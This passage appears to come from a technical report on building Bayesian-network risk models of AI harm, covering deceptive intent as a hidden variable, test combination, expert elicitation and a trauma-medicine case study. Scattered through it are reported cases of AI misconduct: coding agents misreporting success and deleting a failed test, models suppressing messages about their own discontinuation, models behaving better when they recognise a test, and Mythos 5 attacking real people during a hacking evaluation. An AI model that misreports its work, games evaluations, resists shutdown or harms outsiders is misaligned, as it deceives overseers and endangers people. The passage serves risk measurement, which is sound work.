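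A pattern of behaviour is easier to measure than a disposition or a goal. *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as signals from a system that systematically produce false beliefs and lead people to act in the system's favour, so identifying it doesn't require deciding what the system intended. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. This figure matches the experts' 2% only by coincidence. In a milder case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then announced "Integration Tests Converted".

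| Definition | What an informed judge would check | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable disposition | Whether the model deceives across many unrelated tasks | Copies of a model share it, so incidents cluster by model version |
| Goal in one episode | Whether the agent would still deceive if it were sure of the outcome | Deception appears where it pays and stops where it doesn't, even within one model |
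| Pattern of behaviour | How often the agent's statements mislead people in its favour | The past rate continues for as long as tasks and users stay the same |

Defining intent as a pattern makes it something people can measure, with some error, rather than a construct. But a pattern is little help in new situations, such as the first time an agent could gain a lot by lying, and experts wanted the variable for those situations. The invented company's table fits the episode definition best, because the table lets intent vary from one deployment to the next. Under that definition, a test before deployment is an indicator of intent only if the agent's goals persist into deployment, which the calculations below assume.

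### Separating explanations by changing the situation

A single rate of bad behaviour rarely favours one definition over another. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that resists being shut down in a test. The model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or the researchers, who designed the test to produce resistance, may have found a prompt that would have pushed it into almost any behaviour. Varying only whether the model is under threat helps to separate these explanations.

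The researchers, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), did this with 23 language models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an AI assistant chose which messages a chief executive should see and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 features of the settings independently and collected over 600,000 samples. Six features, such as a threat of replacement or the prospect of human review, were strategic, meaning they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. The other six included the calendar date and the amount of irrelevant text.

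If goals drove the bad behaviour, the strategic features should have predicted it better than the non-strategic ones, but the two groups predicted it about equally well. More capable models didn't respond more to strategic features as a group, although some evidence suggested they were more sensitive to a conflict between their goals and those of the humans. These results count against modelling all such behaviour as the product of a hidden goal. They aren't decisive, because much of the behaviour was fairly benign and the researchers describe their division into strategic and non-strategic features as a judgement call.

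A modeller can't use the absolute rates from these tests as rates for deployed systems. The first versions of the tests usually produced no bad behaviour, so the researchers changed the settings until some appeared. Relative effects are more likely to carry over. Järviniemi and colleagues measure them as ratios of odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Moving from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, and so does moving from 33% to 50%. If the prospect of human review halved the odds of deception in tests, a modeller could try halving the odds in deployment too, even if the baseline rates differ.

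### Capability as a position on a scale

Capability is easier to define than intent because testers can give a system tasks and count successes. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, relates those successes to a hidden ability:

P(success) = logistic(a(ability − difficulty)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the probability changes on either side of that point. With a = 1.5 and a task of difficulty 2, a system of ability 1 succeeds 18% of the time and one of ability 3 succeeds 82% of the time. On a task of difficulty 0, systems of ability 2 and 3 would succeed 95% and 99% of the time, so testers would need many such tasks to distinguish the two systems.

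The scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so "ability 2" means nothing until someone ties it to particular tasks. A usable threshold might be the ability at which a system completes half of a published set of tasks that each take an expert a week.

Even then, testers have only an estimate of ability. Suppose the threshold is 2 and they estimate a system's ability at 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the error follows a normal distribution, the probability that the system has already passed the threshold is about 16%. For a successor estimated at 1.9 with the same standard deviation, it is about 40%. A yes/no variable set to the best guess would be "no" for both systems, losing the difference between 16% and 40%.

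Danger may also not change suddenly at the threshold. On the task of difficulty 2, a system of ability 1.9 succeeds 46% of the time and one of ability 2.1 succeeds 54% of the time, though the threshold lies between them. It is usually better to represent ability in the network as a continuous variable, or in several bands, and let the probability of harm depend on it directly. The threshold can then guide decisions, such as when to add safeguards.

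Anthropic's thresholds for its Claude models show both kinds of difficulty. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures did not show AI producing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a November estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If both concern the same quantity and 1.9 is METR's median estimate, the probability that the true figure exceeds 2 is just under half. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the related threshold.

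The capability threshold for novel biological weapons lacks a clear definition. Graders estimated that experts who used Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't crossed the threshold but asks what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Without an answer, a judge couldn't assign a state to the hidden variable even with every test result.

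### What "capability" refers to

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that testers disagree about capability without noticing, because each way of scoring a test assumes a theory of what the test measures. Most published evaluations average scores across questions, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory instead treats capability as a hidden trait that produces the answers. Two systems with the same average can then receive different ability estimates if one failed questions that better separate strong systems from weak ones.

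Another approach treats capability as a list of separate skills. For example, answering 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, so a system with only one of them should fail unless it guesses correctly. Each question has a slip probability, which is the chance that a system with all the required skills gets it wrong, and a guess probability, which is the chance that a system missing any of them gets it right. These probabilities are entries in a conditional probability table. The skills can also depend on one another, in which case the whole model is a Bayesian network.

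The choice matters most for harms that require several steps. Suppose two systems are tested on five skills, all of which an attack requires. The first succeeds 80% of the time on each skill, while the second always succeeds on four and never on the fifth. Both average 80%, but the first has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing the attack if its errors are independent, and the second has no chance.

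Jo and Wilson don't think any of these theories is best for every purpose, but they object to an assumption all of them share, that errors are random. Current AI systems also fail systematically, for instance when someone rewords a question. A benchmark usually has only one wording for each question, so a score of 60% could come from a system that would average 70% over all natural wordings and was unlucky with these, or from one that would average 50% and was lucky. Unless testers assume that the effects of wording average out to zero, the hidden trait isn't identifiable, meaning no amount of such data would determine its value. Trying several wordings of each question would help if they resemble the wordings users choose.

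People who favor modeling capability as a single hidden trait reply that a benchmark average predicts little about tasks outside the benchmark. This part of the dispute can be tested, because a theory of capability should predict results on tasks it was not fitted to.

### Propensities that can be too strong or too weak

In the item-response formula, more ability never lowers the chance of success, but more caution can lead a system to choose worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (expected value $15) and a 1% chance of $500 (expected value $5). A reckless system picks the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one picks the certain $10. Only a system with moderate risk aversion picks the 50% chance of $30, which has the highest expected value.

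They model this with two logistic curves multiplied together:

P(success) = A × logistic(a(propensity − lower limit)) × logistic(a(upper limit − propensity))

The first curve lowers the probability of success when the propensity is too low, and the second lowers it when the propensity is too high, so together they form a hill. The scaling factor A sets the top of the hill to 1. The researchers make the curves steeper when the limits are close together, which keeps the probability of success near 50% at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the second curve disappears and the formula becomes the one for ability.

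Researchers tested twelve language models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, which is giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Another model, GPT-4.1, set the limits for each question using a written rubric. The researchers then instructed each model to show a propensity at seven levels, from −3 to +3, and estimated the level from its answers. The correlation between instructed and estimated levels was at least 0.9 in most cases, with exceptions such as 0.12 for one model told to be introverted or extraverted.

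Following an instruction is an easy case, because the system isn't hiding anything. In a more demanding experiment, researchers tested whether propensities improve predictions of which questions a model will get right. They scored the predictions by how often they ranked a success above a failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, adding propensities to 18 measures of capability raised the score by 0.019 on average, and the score rose for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Propensities seem to add some information that capabilities don't provide, but not much on ordinary exam questions.

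None of the four propensities is deception. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism. Its results show how hard the limits are to set. An LLM wrote each question to have particular limits, and another LLM estimated the limits from the rubric without seeing the intended ones. The estimated and intended limits matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%. A modeller who used these questions to estimate a propensity should treat the limits as uncertain too.

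### Combining test results

An improved version of the invented company's honesty test catches 80% of agents with deceptive intent, up from 60%, and still flags 5% of the others. Of the company's 10,000 autonomous agents, 200 have deceptive intent, and the test flags 160 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. The probability that a flagged agent has deceptive intent is therefore 160 / 650, or about 25%. Most flagged agents are false alarms, even though the test is fairly good, because only 2% of the agents have deceptive intent.

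Suppose the company gives the flagged agents a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among agents with the same intent, one result doesn't help predict the other. On average, the second test flags 80% of the 160 agents with deceptive intent, which is 128, and 5% of the 490 without it, which is 24.5. The probability of deceptive intent after two positives is therefore 128 / 152.5, or about 84%.

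If the tests always agree, the second one flags the same 650 agents and the probability stays at 25%. This would happen if an evaluator ran the same test twice on a system that always gives the same answers, or ran two tests that differ only in their titles.

Real tests probably fall between these extremes. They may share a scenario, a style of prompt or an LLM that judges the answers, and an honest agent that confuses the judge once is likely to do so again. Suppose half of the 490 false alarms have a shared cause and always recur, while the other half recur 5% of the time. The second test then flags about 257 of the 490 honest agents, and the probability of deception after two positives is 33%, compared with the 84% a modeller would report by assuming the tests were independent.

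The remedy is to add an arrow between the two tests in the network, or a shared parent such as "confuses the judge". The company could estimate the overlap in false alarms by running both tests on agents it has good reason to think are honest. Estimating the overlap among deceptive agents is harder because the company has few confirmed examples. It could train some agents to deceive, but they might not fail the tests in the same way as agents that became deceptive by accident.

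### When a system recognises the test

Passing the honesty test lowers the probability that an agent has deceptive intent from 2% to about 0.4%, because 40 of the 200 agents with deceptive intent pass, compared with 9,310 of the others. This assumes that deceptive agents behave in the test as they would in deployment. They might not if they recognise that they may be under test (evaluation awareness).

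*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in December 2026 after testing the newest models, reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's bad behaviour are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of its runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It may not have concluded in all of those runs that it was. But Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, didn't always show such awareness in what it wrote, so Claude Mythos 5.2 may also have been aware in some of the remaining 4%.

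How strongly a pass indicates honesty depends on what deceptive agents do when they recognise a test. For the table below, we assume that 96% of the invented company's agents recognise the honesty test and that recognising it doesn't change how the honest ones behave.

| Deceptive agents that behave well once they recognise the test | Deceptive agents the test catches | Probability of intent after a pass |
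|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.4% |
| Half | 42% | 1.2% |
| Four in five | 19% | 1.7% |
| All | 3% | 2.0% |

In the bottom row, passing the test leaves the prior unchanged. The recognition rate is 96% in every row, so that figure alone can't determine how much to discount a pass. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic's own assessment in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

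One small experiment did measure an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by about four-fifths, which would put the invented company in the third row of the table. But peralice calls the work very tentative, the result comes from one artificial task, and Fable 5.2 may have recognised the test in some runs without being told.

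Test awareness also complicates comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. Either better training or a greater ability to recognise tests could explain the improvement, and pass rates alone are consistent with both.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking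 would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a system's reasoning mentions a simulation.

In a Bayesian network, whether the agent recognises the test becomes a second hidden parent of the test result, alongside intent. The modeller then needs to know how often each kind of agent recognises the test and how each behaves when it does. This should be less of a problem with evidence from real use, like Zhang's coding sessions, though an agent can also wrongly suspect a test there.

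### How many indicators a hidden variable needs

So far we have assumed that the test's error rates are known. If they aren't, the company might try to estimate them, along with the share of deceptive agents, from the pattern of passes and failures. This first requires at least as many independent observed frequencies as there are unknowns.

A model with a yes/no hidden variable and k conditionally independent yes/no indicators has 2k + 1 unknown probabilities: the prior, plus two for each indicator. The data consist of the frequencies of the 2ᵏ possible combinations of results. These must add up to 1, so only 2ᵏ − 1 of them are independent.

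| Indicators | Unknown probabilities | Independent frequencies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Not identifiable |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | Not identifiable |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | Just identifiable |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | Identifiable, with six constraints to spare |

With two indicators, different assumptions about how common deceptive intent is and how accurate the tests are can fit the same data perfectly. If 2% of agents have deceptive intent and each test catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the others, then 6.5% of all agents fail each test and 1.525% fail both. The results are the same if 10% of agents have deceptive intent and each test catches 38% of them and flags 3% of the others. If experts estimate the rate at 2%, running these two tests on more agents could not show whether it is actually 10%.

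A third test with the same error rates as the others would distinguish between these accounts. Among 10,000 agents, about 104 would fail all three tests under the first account and 55 under the second.

Three indicators are enough except in degenerate cases, such as when one test is unrelated to intent or when no agent has deceptive intent. The data also can't show which group is deceptive. A model in which 98% of agents are deceptive, and each test flags 5% of deceptive agents and 80% of honest ones, fits the data exactly as well as the original account. An expert can easily resolve this by specifying that deceptive agents fail honesty tests more often.

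With four indicators, the nine probabilities have to reproduce 15 frequencies, and the six spare constraints give the data a chance to show that the structure is wrong. They also leave room for some dependence. An arrow between two of the tests adds two unknown probabilities, one for each state of intent. Four tests can probably support this, since 11 is still below 15, but three can't. (The count is a minimum requirement. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that a model is identifiable.)

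The calculation divides the agents into whichever two groups make the test results independent within each group, but this doesn't establish that either group is deceptive. If deceptive agents recognise every test and behave well, they will pass along with the honest ones, and the two groups might instead differ in how well they follow complicated instructions. Someone has to examine agents from each group closely to find out what the groups are. Experts' labels for even a few agents could also supply some of the probabilities that the test results don't determine.

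## Setting probabilities from expert judgment and few cases

Experts have to supply the probabilities that can't be estimated from test results and incident records. For the invented company, these are the 2% prior for deceptive intent and the harm rates of 0.02 and 0.10 for agents that have it.

### From a statement to a number

Experts often describe causes in words, such as "deceptive agents are much more dangerous". To fill in a probability table, the modeller has to turn this into a question about a single row, with the state of every parent fixed. For example, the modeller could ask how many of 1,000 autonomous deployments with deceptive intent would end in a harmful incident. The expert should give a range as well as a best estimate, because the width of the range helps determine how much weight the estimate gets later.

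A large network can need hundreds of these answers. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues faced this problem with a network for cancer treatment. They asked experts to mark each answer on a scale labelled with words and numbers, and obtained many probabilities in little time, though these were not necessarily accurate.

Some experts are reluctant to give numbers. Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposes accepting whatever they will say, writing each statement as an equation or inequality, and working out which probabilities satisfy them all. Suppose an expert on the company's agents says only that deceptive intent makes harm more likely. Given the 2% prior and the recorded autonomous rate of 0.005, the rate for deceptive agents must be between 0.005 and 0.25. The upper limit is the rate if the 200 deceptive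 agents had caused all 50 incidents. If the expert adds that deceptive agents are 5 to 20 times as likely to cause harm as the others, the range narrows to between 0.023 and 0.072.

This also works as a check. The 0.10 in the company's table implies that deceptive agents are about 33 times as dangerous as the others. An expert who gave both answers would have contradicted themselves, so the modeller should ask again.

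### Asking several experts

When several experts answer in a meeting, the first or most senior person to speak may sway the rest. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping the experts apart. Each expert sends in estimates and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates until they stabilize (Lorenz and Fritz, *Scalable Delphi*, 2026). A three-round study usually takes three to four months.

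Other protocols allow discussion but control when it happens. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then revise them privately. The modeller combines the final answers mathematically. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts give numbers only after a discussion in which a facilitator encourages consensus, according to Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*. Unlike SHELF, IDEA therefore keeps a record of what experts thought before they heard from their colleagues.

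Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range for each of ten of these questions, and only four of the ranges contain the true value. If each range had a 90% chance of containing the true value, a result this bad would happen about once in 7,000 tries, so this expert's other estimates should get almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those who give narrower ranges get more weight.

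The accuracy of these protocols is hard to judge because modellers mostly use them where nobody knows the answer. Weighting experts by performance doesn't always change the results much. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a study of British bees in which ten experts' calibration scores did not differ significantly, so the modellers weighted the experts equally. In a 2019 study of ice sheets that Lorenz and Fritz re-examined, the performance-weighted median for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming was close to the equally weighted one.

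Calibration questions also have to resemble the questions that experts answer for the risk model. An analyst can test AI experts on how a new model scored on a hacking benchmark, but not on how often deceptive agents cause harm, and an expert could be good at the first question and bad at the second.

Experts who follow a careful protocol can still disagree about what the evidence means. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups estimated how much AI systems would help criminals write malware if the systems could solve certain hacking puzzles. One group considered the puzzles a good sign of real ability and the other didn't, and their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

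How the modeller combines the experts' answers matters most when the probabilities are small. If five experts give 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, the mean is 0.024 and the median is 0.005. The mean depends almost entirely on the last expert, who may be the only one to have thought of something important or may have misread the question. It's better to find out which before choosing between the mean and the median.

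Because formal elicitation is expensive, UK government guidance that Drury and colleagues cite recommends using less formal methods first to choose which variables to elicit formally. Modellers should at least record how they elicited their probabilities. *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* found that fewer than half of the published networks it reviewed used experts for their probabilities, and only half of those came with a description of the process.

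### How much an expert's estimate counts for

Suppose an expert thinks that supervised agents cause harm in 0.4% of deployments, while the company's log has 10 incidents in 10,000, or 0.1%. To combine the two, the modeller can treat the expert's opinion as if it came from imagined deployments, of which *a* were harmful and *b* were harmless. A Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* represents this opinion. Its mean is a / (a + b), and its equivalent sample size is a + b, the number of imagined cases. After the company observes k incidents in n real deployments, the updated estimate is:

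(a + k) / (a + b + n)

The expert's 0.4% fixes the ratio of *a* to *b* but not their total, and the total decides whether the 10 real incidents matter.

| Equivalent sample size | Imagined incidents | Updated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.37% |

In the top row the log practically replaces the expert's opinion, and in the bottom row it hardly moves it. Most experts can't say how many imagined deployments their opinion is worth, but the modeller can work it out from their range. For a Beta distribution:

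equivalent sample size = mean × (1 − mean) / (standard deviation)² − 1

If the expert is 90% sure that the rate is between 0.3% and 0.5%, the standard deviation is about 0.06 percentage points, so the opinion carries the same weight as data from about 10,800 deployments. The updated rate is then 0.26%.

This result should worry the modeller because it is below the expert's whole range and above the 0.05% to 0.18% that is consistent with the log. When two sources conflict this badly, an average of them is probably wrong, and it's worth asking why they differ. For example, the expert may be counting near misses as harm, or the log may be missing incidents.

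The expert may also be overconfident. If 90% ranges like this one contain the true value only half the time, the standard deviation should be about 2.4 times as large. The opinion then carries only as much weight as data from about 1,800 deployments, and the updated rate falls to 0.15%.

A Dirichlet distribution is used in the same way for variables with more than two states. Suppose experts expect 80% of incidents to be minor, 15% serious and 5% critical, with an equivalent sample size of 20. This amounts to 16, 3 and 1 imagined incidents. If 44 of the 50 autonomous incidents are minor, 6 are serious and none are critical, the totals are 60, 9 and 1. The updated probabilities are 86%, 13% and 1.4%, so the probability of a critical incident falls but doesn't reach zero.

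Software often has a default prior, which can distort estimates when harm is rare. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2019) warn in *Learning Bayesian Networks using the Constrained Maximum a Posteriori Probability Method* that the usual defaults pull every row towards equal probabilities. A common default adds one imagined case to each state. In a row with 20 deployments and no incidents, this gives a harm rate of 1/22, or 4.5%, which is nine times the recorded rate for autonomous agents. Only about half the papers in the reporting-standards review described their priors.

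None of these rules can update the rows for deceptive agents. The company doesn't know which of its agents were deceptive, so it has no real cases to add to the imagined ones.

### Estimating tables for a hidden variable

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by filling in the hidden variable with probabilities. It starts from some initial set of tables and repeats two steps:

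1. For each recorded case, use the current tables to calculate the probability of each hidden state.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a case, add them up, and calculate new tables from the totals.

Suppose the company runs EM on its 10,000 autonomous deployments, starting from the 2% prior and harm rates of 0.10 for deceptive agents and 0.00306 for the others. In the first step, each of the 50 incidents has a 40% probability of involving deceptive intent, so they count as 20 deceptive cases. For each of the 9,950 harmless deployments, that probability is about 1.8%, which adds another 180. In the second step, the new prior is 200 / 10,000, or 2%, and the new harm rate for deceptive agents is 20 / 200, or 0.10, so EM returns the same numbers that the experts put in.

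Now suppose it starts from the mistaken table that counts deception twice, with rates of 0.10 and 0.005. The first step then assigns 14.5 incidents and about 180 harmless deployments to deceptive agents. The second step gives a prior of 1.95% and harm rates of 0.074 and 0.0036. Further rounds don't change these values. Both final tables predict exactly 50 incidents, so we can't use the log to choose between them.

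More indicators can make the tables identifiable, but EM may still not find the best tables. Yang and colleagues compare EM to climbing a hill in a landscape with several peaks. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, so the algorithm stops at whichever peak is nearest its starting point. Different starting points can therefore produce contradictory networks from the same data.

The algorithm also has no information about the hidden variable's meaning beyond its starting tables. The two states can swap, or "yes" can come to mean something the experts didn't intend. Suppose 15 of the 50 incidents involve one customer whose agents have a faulty setting, and the fault also makes them fail honesty tests. EM can fit these records well by letting "yes" mean "has the faulty setting". In a log with thousands of incidents from hundreds of customers, a single fault would have little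 influence, but among 50 incidents it may be the strongest pattern.

Modellers can limit this by adding the experts' imagined cases to the totals in the second step. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* did so for hidden variables with strong links to recorded data, giving the experts' tables the weight of one data point. For more conceptual variables, such as a child's susceptibility to severe illness, the modellers left the experts' tables unchanged. Deceptive intent belongs with these conceptual variables until the company has several good indicators of it. With a weight of one, the experts' table would be little more than a starting point.

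Constraints on the direction of an effect also help. According to *Learning from incomplete data in Bayesian networks with qualitative influences* (2016), experts can often reliably say whether one variable makes another more or less likely. Constraining EM to these directions improved its estimates, especially when much of the data was missing. Applying the constraints once at the end worked as well as applying them in every round. Yang and colleagues found that constraints helped most when data were extremely scarce, though different starting points still led to different networks.

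If the company constrained its model so that deceptive agents fail honesty tests more often, this would prevent a swap. It would not prevent the drift towards the faulty setting, because agents with that setting also fail the tests.

### Needing fewer numbers

Each new parent multiplies the size of a table. Blomaard and colleagues give the example of a variable with three parents, all with three states. Its table has 81 entries, and a fourth parent raises this to 243. (A third of these follow from the others, because each row has to add up to 1.)

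The noisy-OR model avoids this growth by assuming that each cause can produce the effect independently. Experts give one probability for each cause, and the effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … for the causes present

Suppose deceptive intent produces harm with probability 0.10, a malicious user with 0.05, a hard task with 0.01, and everything else together with 0.002. If all of these are present, the probability of harm is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.998, or about 15.5%. Experts supply 4 numbers instead of 8, and with ten named causes they would supply 11 instead of 1,024.

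The assumption often fails. Blomaard and colleagues cite a study of three existing networks. In two of them, an extension of noisy-OR for variables with more than two states fitted up to half the tables. Noisy-OR fits badly when causes have an effect mainly in combination. For example, an agent does little harm through deception unless it has both the intent and the ability to deceive its overseers. Noisy-OR would give intent and ability separate chances of causing harm.

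A modeller can deal with this by combining the two parents into an intermediate variable, "willing and able to deceive", and drawing an arrow only from that variable to harm. Drury and colleagues call this divorcing. They compared it with other shortcuts on a Spanish network for heart disease, whose makers learned its tables from 205,087 health records. The test used the 24-row table for anxiety, which depends on high blood pressure, sex, depression and hours of sleep. The average error below is the difference between the shortcut's probability of anxiety and the original, averaged over the rows.

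| Shortcut | Numbers needed | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one parent (depression) | 12 | 2.7 |
| Combine two parents into one yes/no variable | 8 | 2.1 |
| Sort all 24 rows into two groups | 2 | 5.3 |
| Let each parent act independently | 9 | 2.3 |
| Let groups of parents act independently | 14 | 1.5 |

Combining two parents seems to offer the best trade-off here. But these results are best cases, because a computer tuned each shortcut to match a table it already had. Experts would have to choose the groupings and numbers without such a table. The error measure also gives little weight to errors on rare events, and Drury and colleagues chose it partly because people find extreme probabilities hard to judge. An estimate of 0.2% for a true rate of 0.1% would count as an error of only 0.1 percentage points, although it would double the expected number of incidents.

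When the states of every variable have a natural order, such as low, medium and high, experts can describe a few rows and use a formula to fill in the rest. In InterBeta, they describe the best row, where every parent is in its most favourable state, and the worst row, where every parent is in its least favourable state. They can also give each parent a weight. The formula places every other row between these two, according to the parents' weighted states.

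Blomaard and colleagues tested such methods on tables that experts had already filled in completely, for bees, household food security and polar bears. On the largest table, InterBeta with parent weights needed 96% fewer numbers than the full table. Adding the weights reduced the error by nearly 30% compared with using only the best and worst rows. The test measured how well the methods reproduced the experts' answers, so any mistakes in those answers would have counted as correct.

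The worst row is hard for experts to estimate in a model of AI harm, because nobody has seen a highly capable, deceptive agent working without supervision. A variant called ExtraBeta lets experts choose a good row and a bad row that they know something about. It was generally more accurate when the two rows were far apart, so experts who choose rows close together because they are familiar will tend to get less accurate estimates for the rest of the table.

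### A hidden condition in injured patients

These methods have been used together in medicine. Some badly injured people develop trauma-induced coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot properly. Doctors need to recognise it within minutes, but the standard laboratory test is slow and not very accurate. In *Predicting Latent Variables with Knowledge and Data*, Marsh and colleagues (2013) argued that earlier models, by predicting a test result, had confused the condition with its measurements. Their own model treated the condition itself as a hidden variable.

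In *Early identification of Trauma-Induced Coagulopathy*, Perkins, Yet and colleagues drew the structure of their network from published medical knowledge. The network has five hidden causes: poor blood flow to the tissues, tissue injury, acidic blood, low body temperature and blood diluted by fluids. Fourteen observations available during a patient's first assessment, such as heart rate and blood pressure, provide evidence about these causes. The researchers then used EM to learn the probabilities from data on 600 patients treated at the Royal London Hospital between 2007 and 2011, of whom 71 had the condition.

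To train and test the network, they first had to decide which patients had the condition. They classified all 1,091 patients twice, once with the laboratory test and once with EM, which divided them into two groups by their clinical signs, laboratory results and machine measurements of blood clotting. The two methods agreed on 978 patients.

Experts reviewed the other 113 cases, 47 because the methods disagreed and 66 because the blood sample had been damaged and gave no usable laboratory result. Two experts judged each case separately, without seeing the EM result or the structure of the network, and a third helped settle disagreements. Agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.94. The classification also matched the patients' outcomes, since 54% of those with the condition died, compared with 5.5% of the others.

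During development, the researchers also reviewed the cases of patients for whom the network made bad predictions. Each error could point to a fault in the network's structure, a mistake in the data or a limit on where the model applied. They changed the structure only when medical evidence supported the change.

They then tested the network on new patients, measuring how often it estimated a higher risk for a patient with the condition than for one without it (random guessing would score 0.5).

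| Patients | Number | With the condition | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, London | 600 | 71 | 0.93 (0.90–0.95) |
| Later patients, London | 373 | 39 | 0.96 (0.94–0.99) |
| Oxford and Cologne | 118 | 15 | 0.93 (0.85–1.00) |

The result from the other two hospitals is encouraging but is based on only 15 patients with the condition. All three scores may also be somewhat too high, because clinical signs were used in diagnosing the condition as well as in predicting it.

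Performance was lower in a limited trial during actual emergencies, when some observations were missing. In *Bayesian networks may allow better performance and usability than logistic regression*, Wohlgemut, Pisirir and colleagues (2024) report scores of 0.77 within seconds of arrival, 0.84 within three minutes and 0.87 after six to fifteen minutes.

The network did worst where medical knowledge was weakest. Over 80% of the cases it missed were catastrophic head injuries without other major injuries, and doctors don't fully understand how such injuries affect clotting. Tuning the probabilities would not have supplied the missing mechanism.

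These researchers could later judge each patient's true state, which was their main advantage over anyone modelling AI harm. They had good measurements that arrived too late to help the patient but in time to train and check the model, and experts who agreed on how to read them. The company has no agent that it knows to be deceptive. The hospital study also included 967 patients without the condition, whereas AI incident datasets leave out uses that went well. The way blood clots also changed little between 2007 and 2014, while a company may replace its AI model within months.

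The company could still copy the method of sending disagreements to experts. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 autonomous agents are deceptive, and it gives every agent two independent honesty tests, each of which catches 80% of deceptive agents and flags 5% of the others. The tests would give conflicting results for 995 agents, of which 64 would be deceptive. Experts would then review about a tenth of all agents, which is close to the share of cases the trauma experts reviewed. But they would need logs and reruns good enough to settle each case, and they would never see the 8 deceptive agents that passed both tests.

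### Language models as experts

Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as cybersecurity to fill in these tables, so researchers have tried asking language models instead. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) prompted a model to act as a domain expert and supply priors for simple predictive models. This improved predictions when there were few labelled examples. Human experts could improve the priors further by adding what they knew in plain language, without giving numbers.

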